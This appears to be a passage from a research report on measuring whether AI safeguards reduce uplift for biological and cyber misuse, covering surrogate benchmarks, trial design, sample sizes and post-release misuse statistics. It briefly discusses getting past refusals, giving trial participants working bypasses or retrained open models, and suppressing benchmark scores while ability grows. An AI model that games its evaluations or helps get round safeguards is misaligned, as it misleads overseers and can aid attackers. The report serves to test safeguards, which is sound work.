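The last column shows the uncertainty more practically. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) uses this kind of check, hiding one trial's outcome at a time and predicting it from the rest of the data. It also calculates a range for each prediction and checks whether the real result falls inside it. Here the predictions miss by 1.7 points on average and by 2.4 at worst, while the drops are between 0 and 8.

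An R-squared does not show how far a score must fall before we can expect any benefit. Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, explain that no obvious value makes an R-squared good enough, and recommend using it with the surrogate threshold effect. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts, with a stated level of confidence, an effect above zero on the outcome.

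To find it, one calculates a 95 per cent prediction interval, the range in which the result for a new safeguard should fall 95 times in 100. For a score drop of *x*, the interval for the invented data is

*predicted drop* ± 2.78 × 1.58 × √(1 + 1/6 + (*x* − 17.5)²/437.5)

The 1.58 is the typical distance of the six results from the line. The 2.78 is larger than the usual 1.96 because that distance is estimated from only six results. The terms under the root account for the new safeguard's distance from the line and for uncertainty about the line's height and slope. The uncertainty about the slope matters more for drops far from the average of 17.5.

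| Drop in score | Predicted drop in success | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.5 points | −3.5 to 6.5 |
| 20 points | 4.8 points | 0.1 to 9.6 |
| 30 points | 8.1 points | 2.7 to 13.5 |

The lower end of the interval crosses zero when the score drops by about 20 points. A drop of this size is the surrogate threshold effect. A developer whose safeguard lowers the score by 10 points could not claim on this evidence that it reduces success at all. At 20 points, the developer could claim some reduction, but it might be tiny.

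The score would have to fall by about 41 points to predict, with the same confidence, that success will fall by at least 5 points. That is well beyond the largest drop in the data, and a model that starts at 65 per cent on a four-option test would reach the 25 per cent expected from guessing before its score fell that far. For such a model, the score could support a claim that the safeguard has some effect, but not that the effect is large.

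This assumes that the new safeguard resembles the old ones. If the first six were unlearning methods and the seventh is a filter model, the calculation will still produce an interval, but there is little reason to trust it. The same applies if the six were slight variations on one method, because they would provide much less information than six independent safeguards.

### Sampling error in the success rates

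The example treated each drop in success as exact, but a real study would estimate it from a limited number of people. If the true success rates are 15 per cent with the unmodified model and 10 per cent with the safeguarded one, and each group has 200 people, the estimated drop will typically be off by about 3.3 points in either direction, which is two-thirds of the true 5-point drop.

On average, this error does not change the slope of the fitted line, but it scatters the results around it. Suppose every three-point drop in the score lowered the true success rate by exactly one point. Six trials of that size, testing safeguards with the score drops in the table, would still give an average R-squared of only about 0.53. A researcher who ignored the sampling error would conclude that the score was a mediocre predictor and set the threshold too high. If the score had no real relationship to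 the success rate, six safeguards would still produce an R-squared of at least 0.5 by chance about one time in nine.

Real results would probably be less tidy than those in the worked example. Even if the score predicted the outcome perfectly, each group would need nearly 900 people to bring the typical sampling error down to 1.6 points, the scatter in the example. Six separate trials of that size would need more than 10,000 participants, compared with 153 in Boston.

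Statisticians handle the problem by separately estimating the errors within each trial and the real differences between treatments. Only the errors shrink as a trial grows. Bujkiewicz and colleagues build their method on this distinction. A simpler, two-stage approach estimates the effects in each trial and then fits a line through them. The fit should at least give more weight to precise trials. Molenberghs and colleagues warn that this approach doesn't correct for measurement error in the surrogate, unlike the full method, which does so automatically. Corrections exist, but Sofeu and Rondeau report that the calculations often fail.

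Error in the score causes a different bias by flattening the line, which makes the score appear to matter less than it does. This should be minor for a test with more than a thousand questions but could be serious for a hacking test with 41 tasks. If the proxy comes from participants' transcripts, a group that happens to contain more skilled people will probably receive more help and also succeed more often. The errors in *S* and *T* will then be correlated, which can create an association where none exists.

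Rare successes make this test harder. Callegaro and Tibaldi took a simulated data set with 50 subgroups of 20 people and an R-squared of 0.77. They then replaced the continuous outcome with a yes-or-no event that the vaccine prevented in 95 per cent of cases. Many vaccinated subgroups had no events, for which the usual method estimates a practically infinite effect, and the R-squared fell to 0.17. In a separate simulation with a true R-squared of 0.9 and a highly effective vaccine, the usual method gave 0.46 on average, while two methods that pull extreme estimates towards moderate values gave about 0.7. Measuring the effect in percentage points avoids infinite estimates, but a trial in which nobody succeeds with the safeguarded model still leaves much uncertainty about the true success rate.

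### Correlates of uplift

Two proposals aim to connect benchmarks to human trials without running a new trial for every model. One, SecureBio's "correlates of uplift", takes its name from vaccine research, where a correlate of protection is an immune measurement, such as an antibody level, that predicts whether a vaccine will protect people. Callegaro and Tibaldi rank such measurements in three levels. The weakest correlates with the risk of disease. A stronger one predicts how well a vaccine works in the setting of the original trial, and the strongest does so across populations and settings. A benchmark could be a correlate of uplift at any of these levels, but only the strongest would let a developer skip trials for new kinds of users.

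SecureBio suggests using the detailed records from a trial to test benchmarks. If one model helped participants avoid a common mistake and another didn't, researchers could check whether the first model also does better on a benchmark question about that technique. They could also compare the gap in uplift between two models with the gap in their benchmark scores, and write new questions for problems that no existing benchmark covers. For example, the Boston models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, so a test of choosing sequences might predict success at the assembly task better than a general virology test.

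This method has a clear advantage over comparing total scores because it starts with the reasons people failed. But it requires judging what would have happened if the model had answered differently. One reader of SecureBio's proposal suggested going through the Boston records this way, but warned that it would take many assumptions and probably give no clear answer. SecureBio has not yet calculated a correlation.

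### Predicting uplift from benchmarks

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a formula that would predict a model's uplift ratio, *U*, from its scores on several benchmarks:

*U* ~ β₁*BM*₁ + β₂*BM*₂ + … + βₙ*BM*ₙ

Each *BM* is a benchmark score, and each β is the change in uplift associated with one more point on that benchmark. Researchers would estimate the βs from past trials and use the formula to predict uplift after small updates to a model. They would run new trials as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift crossed a threshold. The formula would differ by type of harm. For biology it might combine graduate-level exams with a test of following instructions, and for cybersecurity it might combine general programming with writing exploits.

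The proposal is sensible, but there is hardly any data for it. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published evaluations of uplift, but only five report a ratio. Those five report nine ratios in total, ranging from 0.94 to 2.5, for tasks as different as planning an attack and reconstructing a virus. With eight benchmarks and a constant, the formula would fit nine ratios perfectly even if the benchmarks had nothing to do with biology.

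The ratios also vary for reasons that no benchmark could predict. In Anthropic's trials on plans for acquiring a biological weapon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in another. The model's benchmark scores were the same in both, so the difference must come from the participants, the details of the trial or chance. For reconstructing a virus, its ratio was 1.32. Researchers would need several trials with the same task and the same kind of participants to estimate how much the model itself contributes.

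The tasks in these trials are themselves only proxies. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones, and accepting a harmless task as a substitute if the correlation is at least 0.25. This threshold is low because a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation. Elsewhere they suggest an R-squared above 0.25, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.5. Even this is far below the values at which cancer researchers came to trust a surrogate.

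### Models altered to score low

A formula that predicts the outcome from the score in ordinary models could be accurate for new ordinary models and still fail for models with safeguards, just as bone density predicts fractures in untreated women but not in women who take fluoride. This could happen because ordinary models with high scores also tend to give clear instructions and notice a user's mistakes, and unlearning is meant to preserve those abilities.

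Suppose that, across ordinary models, each extra 10 points on a hazardous-knowledge test goes with 2 more percentage points of uplift. A model that scores 30 gives an uplift of 1 point, and one that scores 70 gives 9. A developer uses unlearning to lower the stronger model's score from 70 to 30. On that trend, its uplift would fall to 1 point. But if most of the help came from explaining published protocols and finding mistakes, which the unlearned model can still do, the uplift might fall only to 8.

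The formula can also miss a real benefit. A filter model that blocks users' requests does not change the underlying model's score if testers run the benchmark with the filter off, so the formula would predict no reduction in uplift, however well the filter worked. SecureBio warns of a more deliberate mismatch, in which a company could suppress a test score while the underlying ability grows.

Researchers could test for this problem by giving some people an unlearned model that scores 30 per cent and others an ordinary, weaker model with the same score. If the score is a good proxy across both kinds of model, the two groups should succeed about equally often. If people with the unlearned model do much better, developers should not use a formula derived from ordinary models to judge unlearning.

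The relevant data for predicting a safeguard's effect are pairs of models that differ only in that safeguard, as in the table of six. The pairs also need to cover the method in question. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* notes that a marker can meet Prentice's conditions for one treatment and fail them for another, so data filtering, unlearning and refusal training may each need a separate fitted line. With only two safeguards of each kind, each line would pass exactly through both points, and researchers could not tell how well any of the three scores predicts the outcome.

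## Designing a trial in which the safeguard is the treatment

Comparing scores with outcomes requires trials that randomly assign people to versions of a model that differ only in the safeguard. Researchers can borrow most of the method from existing uplift trials, whose organisers already know how to recruit novices, keep the groups apart and judge their work. But a harmless task may not trigger the safeguard. A safeguard that only partly works also has a smaller effect than the uplift, so the trial needs more people to detect it.

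### Which groups to compare

The smallest useful trial has three arms. Participants in all three have a search engine and ordinary reference works. The internet arm has nothing else, the unmodified arm also has the model without the safeguard, and the safeguarded arm also has the model with it. The uplift is how much better the unmodified arm performs than the internet arm, and the removal effect is how much better the unmodified arm performs than the safeguarded arm.

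A developer that leaves out the unmodified arm to save money may be unable to tell whether the safeguard reduced uplift. If 7 per cent of people succeed with the internet and 7 per cent with the safeguarded model, the safeguard may have removed a large uplift, or there may have been none to remove. A safeguarded arm in the Boston trial would have had this problem, because the models there made no detectable difference to how many people finished. Researchers should therefore commit in advance to drawing conclusions from the safeguarded arm only if clearly more people succeed in the unmodified arm than in the internet arm.

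A pilot with only the internet and unmodified arms can show whether the task is suitable, but it has to be large enough. Hong and colleagues assumed that 58.5 per cent of their internet arm would assemble the DNA and 42 per cent would produce the virus. The actual figures were 18 and 12 per cent, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. Expert advice and pilot testing had made the tasks look easier than they were.

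Further arms can test different strengths of one method, such as light and heavy unlearning, or different methods, such as refusal training and a filter model. Each arm gives another drop in score to compare with a drop in success. Another useful arm would use a model that has unlearned an irrelevant subject, such as medieval history. If success falls there too, the method works partly by making the model worse at everything.

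Data filtering is the hardest method to include, because the developer has to train a second model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues have published matched pairs of filtered and unfiltered models, but those models are probably too weak to give novices any uplift.

### Letting some people switch

Half the participants in each arm should use only the tools they are given, and the other half should also be free to use any other model they can find. Results from the restricted half show how much the safeguard reduces the model's usefulness, while results from the unrestricted half are closer to what would happen after release. In the internet arm, the unrestricted half also shows what people could do if the developer had never released the model.

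The effect among free participants may be too small to measure directly. In the earlier example with models A and B, A's safeguard lowered average success from 15 to 11.3 per cent when people could switch. Detecting that drop would take about 1,300 people per group. Researchers could more easily record how many people leave after a refusal, how soon they leave, and which model they switch to. About 100 people are enough to estimate the share who leave to within 10 percentage points.

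### A harmless task that still sets off the safeguard

Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among their criteria for a laboratory task, and the task must remain safe even when a novice makes mistakes. Its harmless ingredients must not be able to form something hazardous if mixed wrongly. They also recommend dividing the task into segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. If the task is too easy, researchers can allow less time or mislabel some samples.

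The Boston tasks were safe partly because they did not build on one another. Participants grew one kind of cell, assembled unrelated DNA in harmless bacteria, and used ready-made DNA to produce a virus that cannot copy itself unaided. Hong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody had to combine the steps into one project.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a formal way to argue that a harmless task resembles a dangerous one. Experts rate each task on 18 features, including its complexity, the biology it requires and how easily others could detect it, and a formula turns the two sets of ratings into a similarity score. Researchers then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to learn how similar two tasks must be before uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. In the worked example, making a harmless protein and planning to acquire dual-use materials have a similarity of 0.78,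 which gives an 88 per cent chance that the first is an adequate stand-in for the second. But the 88 per cent rests on numbers chosen for illustration. Real ones would have to come from pairs of harmless tasks, since nobody can run the dangerous task.

When a safeguard trial replaces a dangerous subject with a harmless one, the developer has to extend the safeguard to the harmless subject, even if the tasks are alike. Otherwise, a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses should let questions about a harmless one through, and the trial would find no effect from removing the filter even if it worked perfectly. Nikolić and colleagues made a similar extension when they made models refuse mathematics questions. The extended safeguard is an imitation of the real one, so the developer also needs evidence that the imitation is a fair one.

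For a refusal safeguard, that means checking that both versions decline a similar share of requests and that specialists need about as long to bypass each one. For unlearning, scores on the two subjects should fall by similar amounts and recover at similar rates when the model is retrained. The match may be poor, because harmless laboratory methods probably appear far more often in training data than dangerous ones, which could make the harmless methods harder to remove.

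### Persistence and incentives

A volunteer who meets a refusal can give up and wait for the session to end. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and people attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. A safeguard trial should probably tie much of the pay to success and allow weeks for the work, so that people have a reason and the time to rephrase a question twenty times. They also need practice using models. The Boston participants had four hours of training, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, warned in a published account of the trial that many of them may have been slow to learn to use the models well.

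Even well-paid novices will rarely find a bypass that a specialist would, but outside the trial they may not have to, because someone else can post it. Researchers could give a random half of the safeguarded arm a working bypass, or a copy of an open-weight model that specialists have already retrained. The difference between the two halves would show how much of the removal effect depends on the bypass staying secret.

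### Blinding and contamination

Participants in an ordinary uplift trial know whether they have access to a model. In a safeguard trial, the unmodified and safeguarded versions can look identical, and the researchers can use an alias to hide which one a participant has, as Reflection AI did when it compared Beam with Kimi K3. Refusals will still reveal the safeguarded version, whereas an unlearned model will only appear to lack the knowledge. Asking participants at the end which version they think they had would show how well the blinding worked.

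The people who judge the results should not know which arm each result came from either. In Boston, two coordinators who played no part in the assessment collected the samples, mixed those from both arms and passed them on under random codes. Trials that grade written work should also remove transcripts and refusals before grading. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, also calls for the same interface in every arm, apart from the AI help, and a minimum level of agreement between graders.

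Contamination is the use of a tool assigned to another arm. Hong and colleagues blocked AI sites, including the AI summaries on search pages, on both the devices and the network. They also banned homework. Four of the 76 people in the internet arm still reported occasional use of AI tools, and others may have used them without reporting it. Excluding those four did not change any conclusion.

In a safeguard trial, the larger worry is that people in the safeguarded arm will use an unprotected model at home. Suppose the unmodified model raises success from 6.6 to 21.6 per cent and the safeguard removes the whole increase, but a fifth of the safeguarded arm secretly gets the full benefit of an unprotected model. That arm's success rate will be 9.6 per cent, and the safeguard's measured effect will be 12 percentage points instead of 15. The number of people needed in each arm rises from 81 to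 140.

The main analysis should count all participants in the arm they were randomly assigned to, even those who cheated by using another model. Dropping them would bias the comparison, because they are probably more resourceful than the rest. Participants can also share a bypass with each other, so those in different arms should work in separate rooms.

The model can change during a trial. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials, describes mid-study updates to models and safety filters as a problem with little precedent in other fields. The Boston participants gained access to a new OpenAI model on day 28 and a new Claude model on day 35. That was tolerable because the trial tested whatever the leading companies offered that summer. A safeguard trial needs frozen copies of the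 model with and without the safeguard, or the difference between them may have nothing to do with the safeguard.

### Endpoints and preregistration

The main endpoint should be success at the whole task, because a person who completes two steps out of three has not made a virus. But few people may succeed, which would make a safeguard's effect harder to detect. If a model doubles the odds of success, detecting this takes about 400 people per arm when 6.6 per cent succeed without the model, but about 134 when half do. More people reach intermediate endpoints, so these can help show where a safeguard acts. In Boston, participants reached a milestone if they grew cells through one transfer to a fresh dish with over 70 per cent alive, while full success required three transfers and a higher survival rate.

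*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. This suits trials of safeguards because unlearning, for example, might make a protocol harder to find but leave the model just as good at explaining why the cells died. Researchers should also record how long participants take to reach each step, since some safeguards only delay people. An effect on an early step is still a proxy for an effect on the whole task, and developers should report it as one.

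Preregistration means filing the plan with a registry before the results are known. Hong and colleagues registered their design before the trial and their analysis before anyone could see which arm a result came from. After the laboratory work ended, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success, because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original figure. This change is easier to accept because the researchers still did not know which arm it would favour. They used a one-sided test, for whether models helped. A safeguard trial needs a two-sided test, because a refusal can lead people to switch to a better model and succeed more often.

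The developer should also register the removal effect that its score predicts. Otherwise almost any result can later look consistent with the score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep a confidential registry for plans that contain details that would help an attacker.

*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for the eventual claim, which must name the population, task, type of AI access, effect size and uncertainty, comparison group and period. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for benchmarks, but several of its items apply equally to trials. Developers should state the exact model version, which safeguards were active, and what result would have changed their conclusion. They can give sensitive details to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

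### How many people the trial needs

METR gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a future result that would matter for policy. Added to the 6.6 per cent who succeeded in Boston with the internet alone, that makes 21.6 per cent with an unmodified model. For a two-sided 5 per cent test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people in each arm is

*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

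The 1.960 comes from the 5 per cent test and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates in the two arms. If the safeguard removes the whole uplift, they are 0.216 and 0.066, and

*n* = 7.851 × (0.1693 + 0.0616) / 0.15² = 80.6, or 81 people.

If it removes half, the safeguarded arm succeeds 14.1 per cent of the time, and

*n* = 7.851 × (0.1693 + 0.1211) / 0.075² = 405.3, or 406 people.

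| Share of the uplift removed | Success with the unmodified model | Success with the safeguarded model | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21.6% | 6.6% | 81 |
| Half | 21.6% | 14.1% | 406 |
| A quarter | 21.6% | 17.9% | about 1,760 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The rest of the increase comes from the safeguarded arm's higher success rate, which is subject to more random variation. A trial with 81 people per arm would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a safeguard that removes half the uplift.

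Three arms of 406 people make a total of 1,218, about eight times as many as in Boston. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

Several safeguards can share one unmodified arm. With four safeguards, five equal arms of 406 would need 2,030 people. Making the unmodified arm twice as large as each of the others reduces the total to about 1,730. But a chance error in the shared arm shifts every estimated removal effect by the same amount. This would move a line fitted through the safeguards up or down without changing its slope, which would change the surrogate threshold effect.

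### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A developer that finds no significant difference between the safeguarded arm and the internet arm of a small trial can't conclude that the uplift has gone, because a small trial will produce this result for almost any safeguard. If the safeguard does nothing and the full 15 points of uplift remain, a standard test with 20 people per arm would still find no significant difference about five times in six. Reflection AI based its conclusion that neither of its two models gives novices material uplift on 20 people in total, and its own report describes the result as not statistically significant.

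A larger trial can still mislead if each model is compared only with the internet. Suppose each arm has 81 people, and 5 succeed with the internet, 17 with the unmodified model and 12 with the safeguarded one. The unmodified model does significantly better than the internet (p = 0.006) and the safeguarded model does not (p = 0.07), but this doesn't show that the safeguard worked. The two models differ by only 5 successes, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.3), and the safeguarded model's uplift over the internet could be as high as 18 percentage points.

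Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing instead. Researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and try to rule out larger differences in either direction. With a margin of 5 points and a 5 per cent risk of error on each side, this means checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. A small trial has a wide interval and fails the test, so the burden of proof falls on the developer.

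If the safeguard removes all the uplift, showing equivalence to the internet arm within 5 points takes about 423 people per arm. A developer mostly needs the upper limit, because leaving attackers worse off than they would be with no model raises no safety objection. Testing only that limit takes about 305 people per arm, or about 1,900 with a margin of 2 points. The 81 people in the earlier calculation are therefore enough to show that a completely effective safeguard has some effect, but far too few to show that it removes all the uplift.

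Researchers disagree about how strict the tests should be. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a threshold of p below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false results in a young field set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual 0.05 and ask for a 95 per cent chance of detection, because missing a dangerous uplift is worse than a false alarm. The lenient threshold makes sense for testing whether the unmodified model is dangerous, but the stricter one seems right for testing whether the safeguard works, because the worse mistake there is to credit a useless safeguard. At the stricter threshold, a trial needs about 690 people per arm for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the safeguard has removed half the uplift.

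### What it costs

METR estimates that the Boston trial cost $1.9 million. It estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting questions, cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million, so a trial can cost less than a benchmark. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but most of these benchmarks now become too easy for new models within months. Staff were harder to find than money, because the trial took four people more than a year.

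METR also says that most costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. That applies when the same people use the extra model, but a new safeguard arm needs its own participants. The Boston trial cost about $12,400 per participant, so a trial with 1,218 people would cost about $15 million if all costs grew in proportion. The actual cost should be lower, but even at $20 an hour, paying each person for 156 hours in the laboratory would cost $3,120, or over $3 million for the extra thousand or so participants. A group of companies could afford that once or twice, but hardly for every safeguard.

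METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use between trials. It limits this schedule to releases that a company can reverse, because the company can tighten the safeguards on its own servers if a later trial shows they are too weak. For open-weight models, the trial has to come before the release.

### Cheaper designs

A trial can avoid laboratory work by asking participants to write a protocol and experts to grade it. Grades also provide more information than a pass or fail. The trial needs only about 63 people per arm to detect a moderate effect of half a standard deviation. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* describes an early trial of this kind, which scored answers for accuracy and completeness on a ten-point scale.

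The drawback of written trials is that experts have to guess whether a plan would work. Gupta and colleagues, whose Amazon study used 67 experts, acknowledge that such ratings are projections rather than observations. A safeguard that spoils the written plan might make no difference to someone who would have failed in the laboratory anyway. Written trials are probably best for screening many safeguards, a few of which can then go through a laboratory trial to check that the ranking holds.

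Testing each person with both versions of the model requires fewer participants, because everyone serves as their own comparison. In a safeguard trial, people could do one short task with each version, but the order has to be random. In Amazon's study, the only group that worked on two days planned without the model and then revised with it. No group revised without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from a second day's work. Testing people twice would not work for long laboratory projects, because they would carry skills such as growing cells from the first project into the second.

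Language models that simulate novice users cost even less. They can try thousands of rephrasings overnight, which makes them useful for finding weak points before a trial. But the novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* often did worse with models than the models did alone, so a simulated novice is likely to get more out of a model than a real novice would. It may also supply the knowledge that the safeguard removed, unless its own model has lost that knowledge too. Fixed questions with no user, like Mahato's, are even weaker evidence of what people could do.

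### Ethical limits

The Boston novices could use models without safety classifiers, but only on study devices, during study hours, and for harmless tasks. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the work, safety officers watched the laboratory, and outside experts in biosecurity, virology and national security decided whether the results were safe to publish. These precautions look like a reasonable minimum for any trial with an unguarded model.

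Some written trials have gone further, such as Anthropic's, in which people used a version of Claude without safeguards to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Nobody makes anything in such a trial, but participants may learn from it, and the best plans are themselves dangerous. Researchers should at least screen participants, tightly control the plans and never share the model's weights. Gupta and colleagues rule out letting anyone carry out such a plan.

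These trials need a separate biosecurity review, in addition to an ordinary ethics board, to weigh the long-range effects of applying their findings. Under US rules, ethics boards should not consider those effects. Their main job is to protect participants, but the people at greatest risk are outsiders who have not consented. The biosecurity review matters most in trials with trained biologists, who could do far more with an unguarded model than novices could.

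A safeguard trial can avoid much of this danger. If the developer has extended the safeguard to a harmless subject, the two versions of the model need to differ only on that subject. Both can keep their full protection against questions about real weapons, so nobody has to receive an unguarded model. That protection may block some legitimate questions in both arms and reduce the uplift. The developer can check for this beforehand by having the models attempt the task alone.

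## Looking for an effect after release

Once a model is in public use, nobody can observe how many attacks would have succeeded without its safeguard, so researchers have to estimate that number from a comparison. Even the attacks that do happen are hard to count, because developers, security firms and police don't detect all misuse.

### What the published figures count

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from Russian espionage to a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic chose them as its most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". They are good evidence of what attackers can do with a model, but a longer list next year would not mean that misuse had grown. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also consists of case studies. Google Threat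 Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) has somewhat wider coverage. It draws on break-ins that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated as well as on activity in Google's Gemini models, so it can include attackers who used another company's AI.

Counts of banned accounts are even harder to interpret, although they look more like a measure of misuse. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and 690,000 in the first half of 2025, when it also reversed 1,000 bans on appeal (Anthropic, 2025). It banned 1.45 million in the second half of that year. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. These totals cover every kind of rule-breaking. The 2026 page also lists breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions as grounds for action, whereas the 2025 page mentioned only the usage policy.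 To learn anything about dangerous misuse, a reader would need to know how many accounts were active and how many of the bans involved weapons or hacking.

Better detection can raise the number of misusers a developer finds even as misuse falls. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model and the developer detects 10 per cent of them. A year later, a safeguard has cut the number of misusers to 800, but the developer now detects 25 per cent. The number detected doubles from 100 to 200. The developer could correct for this by running both years' conversations through the same detector, provided it has kept them. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If it repeated exactly the same search every month, a change in the number of efforts found would be more informative than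 a change in the number of bans.

The number of banned accounts is also a poor guide to the number of people misusing a model. Anthropic found that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had reached Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, so banning them adds thousands to the total for a single company. A lone hacktivist attacked European political parties for a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and stopping that person may not add any banned accounts.

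Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Anthropic considers this consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous, but a successful safeguard could produce the same rise. Suppose 67 of 100 users were low-risk. If refusals drove away 41 of them and none of the 33 riskier users, the riskier users would make up 56 per cent of those who remained. The sample may also over-represent elaborate attacks, because Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and elaborate attacks probably leave more detail.

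Sources outside the AI companies have different gaps. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, grows when journalists take more interest in AI. The CVE list, the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities, grows when defenders search harder. Lists of flaws that attackers have exploited are closer to a measure of harm, but the share of recorded flaws that have been exploited can mislead. If defenders double the number of recorded flaws by finding ones that no attacker would have used, that share halves even though no attacks were prevented.

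| Source | What it counts | Out of what | Why it can rise without more misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse reports | Cases a developer chose to describe | All misuse, which is unknown | Investigators find or publish more |
| Account bans | Accounts closed for breaking any rule | All active accounts | Detection improves, or banned users open new accounts |
| Incident databases | Events that somebody noticed and submitted | All incidents, which are unknown | The press covers AI more closely |
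| Vulnerability lists | Reported software flaws | All flaws, which are unknown | Defenders search harder |
| Exploitation lists | Flaws known to have been used in attacks | Recorded flaws | More victims monitor their systems |
| Police and court cases | Suspects known to have used AI | Cases in which police checked | Police search more chat histories |

A better measure might be the time between the release of a software fix and the first attack on systems that have not installed it. Attackers now use AI to identify the flaw an update repaired and build an attack that exploits it, according to Mancini (2026), in *Google*. Researchers know how many fixes companies have released, so this measure has a denominator. If a safeguard hindered attackers, the time should lengthen, or at least shrink more slowly.

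### Comparisons that could isolate a safeguard

A developer could introduce a safeguard on some products before others, ideally in random order, and use the products still without it to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The comparison fails if users move between products. Suppose products X and Y each have 100 people misusing them, and a filter on X drives away 60, of whom 45 move to Y. X now has 40 and Y has 145, a difference of 105, but the total number of people misusing the two products has fallen by only 15.

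Anthropic describes one user who moved in this way. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so all the exchanges used two of its weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the researcher received much less help than a stronger model would have given, which is a plausible judgement rather than a measurement. Introducing safeguards region by region would have a similar weakness, because this researcher and several others had disguised their location by routing traffic through servers in the United States.

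Researchers could also compare attacks during a model's restricted release with attacks after a similar model becomes widely available. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before the public had a model with similar hacking skills. However, the organisations were repairing flaws in the meantime, which could reduce later attacks and hide the effect of wider access. Low misuse among vetted organisations is also weak evidence of what the public would do.

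Suddenly withdrawing a model could provide a sharper contrast. Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped access in June, after the US government barred non-US users from its most advanced models. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Access Ban Amid National Security Concerns* identifies the suspended models as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Fable 5 had been public for only a few days, too short a period to compare with the suspension. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models up to August, so its own data contain no misuse that the suspension could have reduced. Even a fall in attacks would have shown the effect of removing a whole model, not of adding a safeguard.

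An open-weight release also gives researchers a known date after which anyone can start removing the model's refusals. A rise in attacks in the following months would suggest that safeguards on hosted models had been holding attackers back. The rise might be gradual because someone has to retrain the model first, and other new models may appear in the same months. This comparison would not isolate the effect of data filtering, because a developer that releases a filtered model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, does not normally release an unfiltered copy as well.

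### A worked design

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by comparing attack techniques. Suppose the leading developers all start blocking help with custom malware on the same date, but change nothing that affects password guessing. A security firm records both kinds of attack on its clients before and after that date. Because the firm counts attacks on victims, the result does not depend on how well the developers detect misuse, and the count includes attacks by people who switched to a different model. The figures below are invented and show attacks per 1,000 clients.

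| Technique | Six months before | Six months after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom malware (help blocked) | 40 | 44 | 1.10 |
| Password guessing (no change) | 50 | 65 | 1.30 |

Malware attacks rose by 10 per cent, from 40 to 44. If they had grown as fast as password guessing, which rose by 30 per cent, they would have reached 40 × 1.30 = 52, so the actual figure was 15 per cent lower. A before-and-after comparison of malware attacks alone would show only the rise and suggest that the safeguard had failed. Comparing the two growth rates is a difference-in-differences design, here applied to ratios.

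With 5,000 clients, the four counts would be 200, 220, 250 and 325. The standard error of the logarithm of the estimated effect is

√(1/200 + 1/220 + 1/250 + 1/325) = 0.129

The 95 per cent confidence interval then runs from a 34 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase, so the firm could not rule out that the safeguard had no effect. With 20,000 clients, the interval would run from a 25 per cent reduction to a 4 per cent reduction. Both calculations assume that attacks are independent, so the true uncertainty would be larger if a single campaign hit fifty clients at once.

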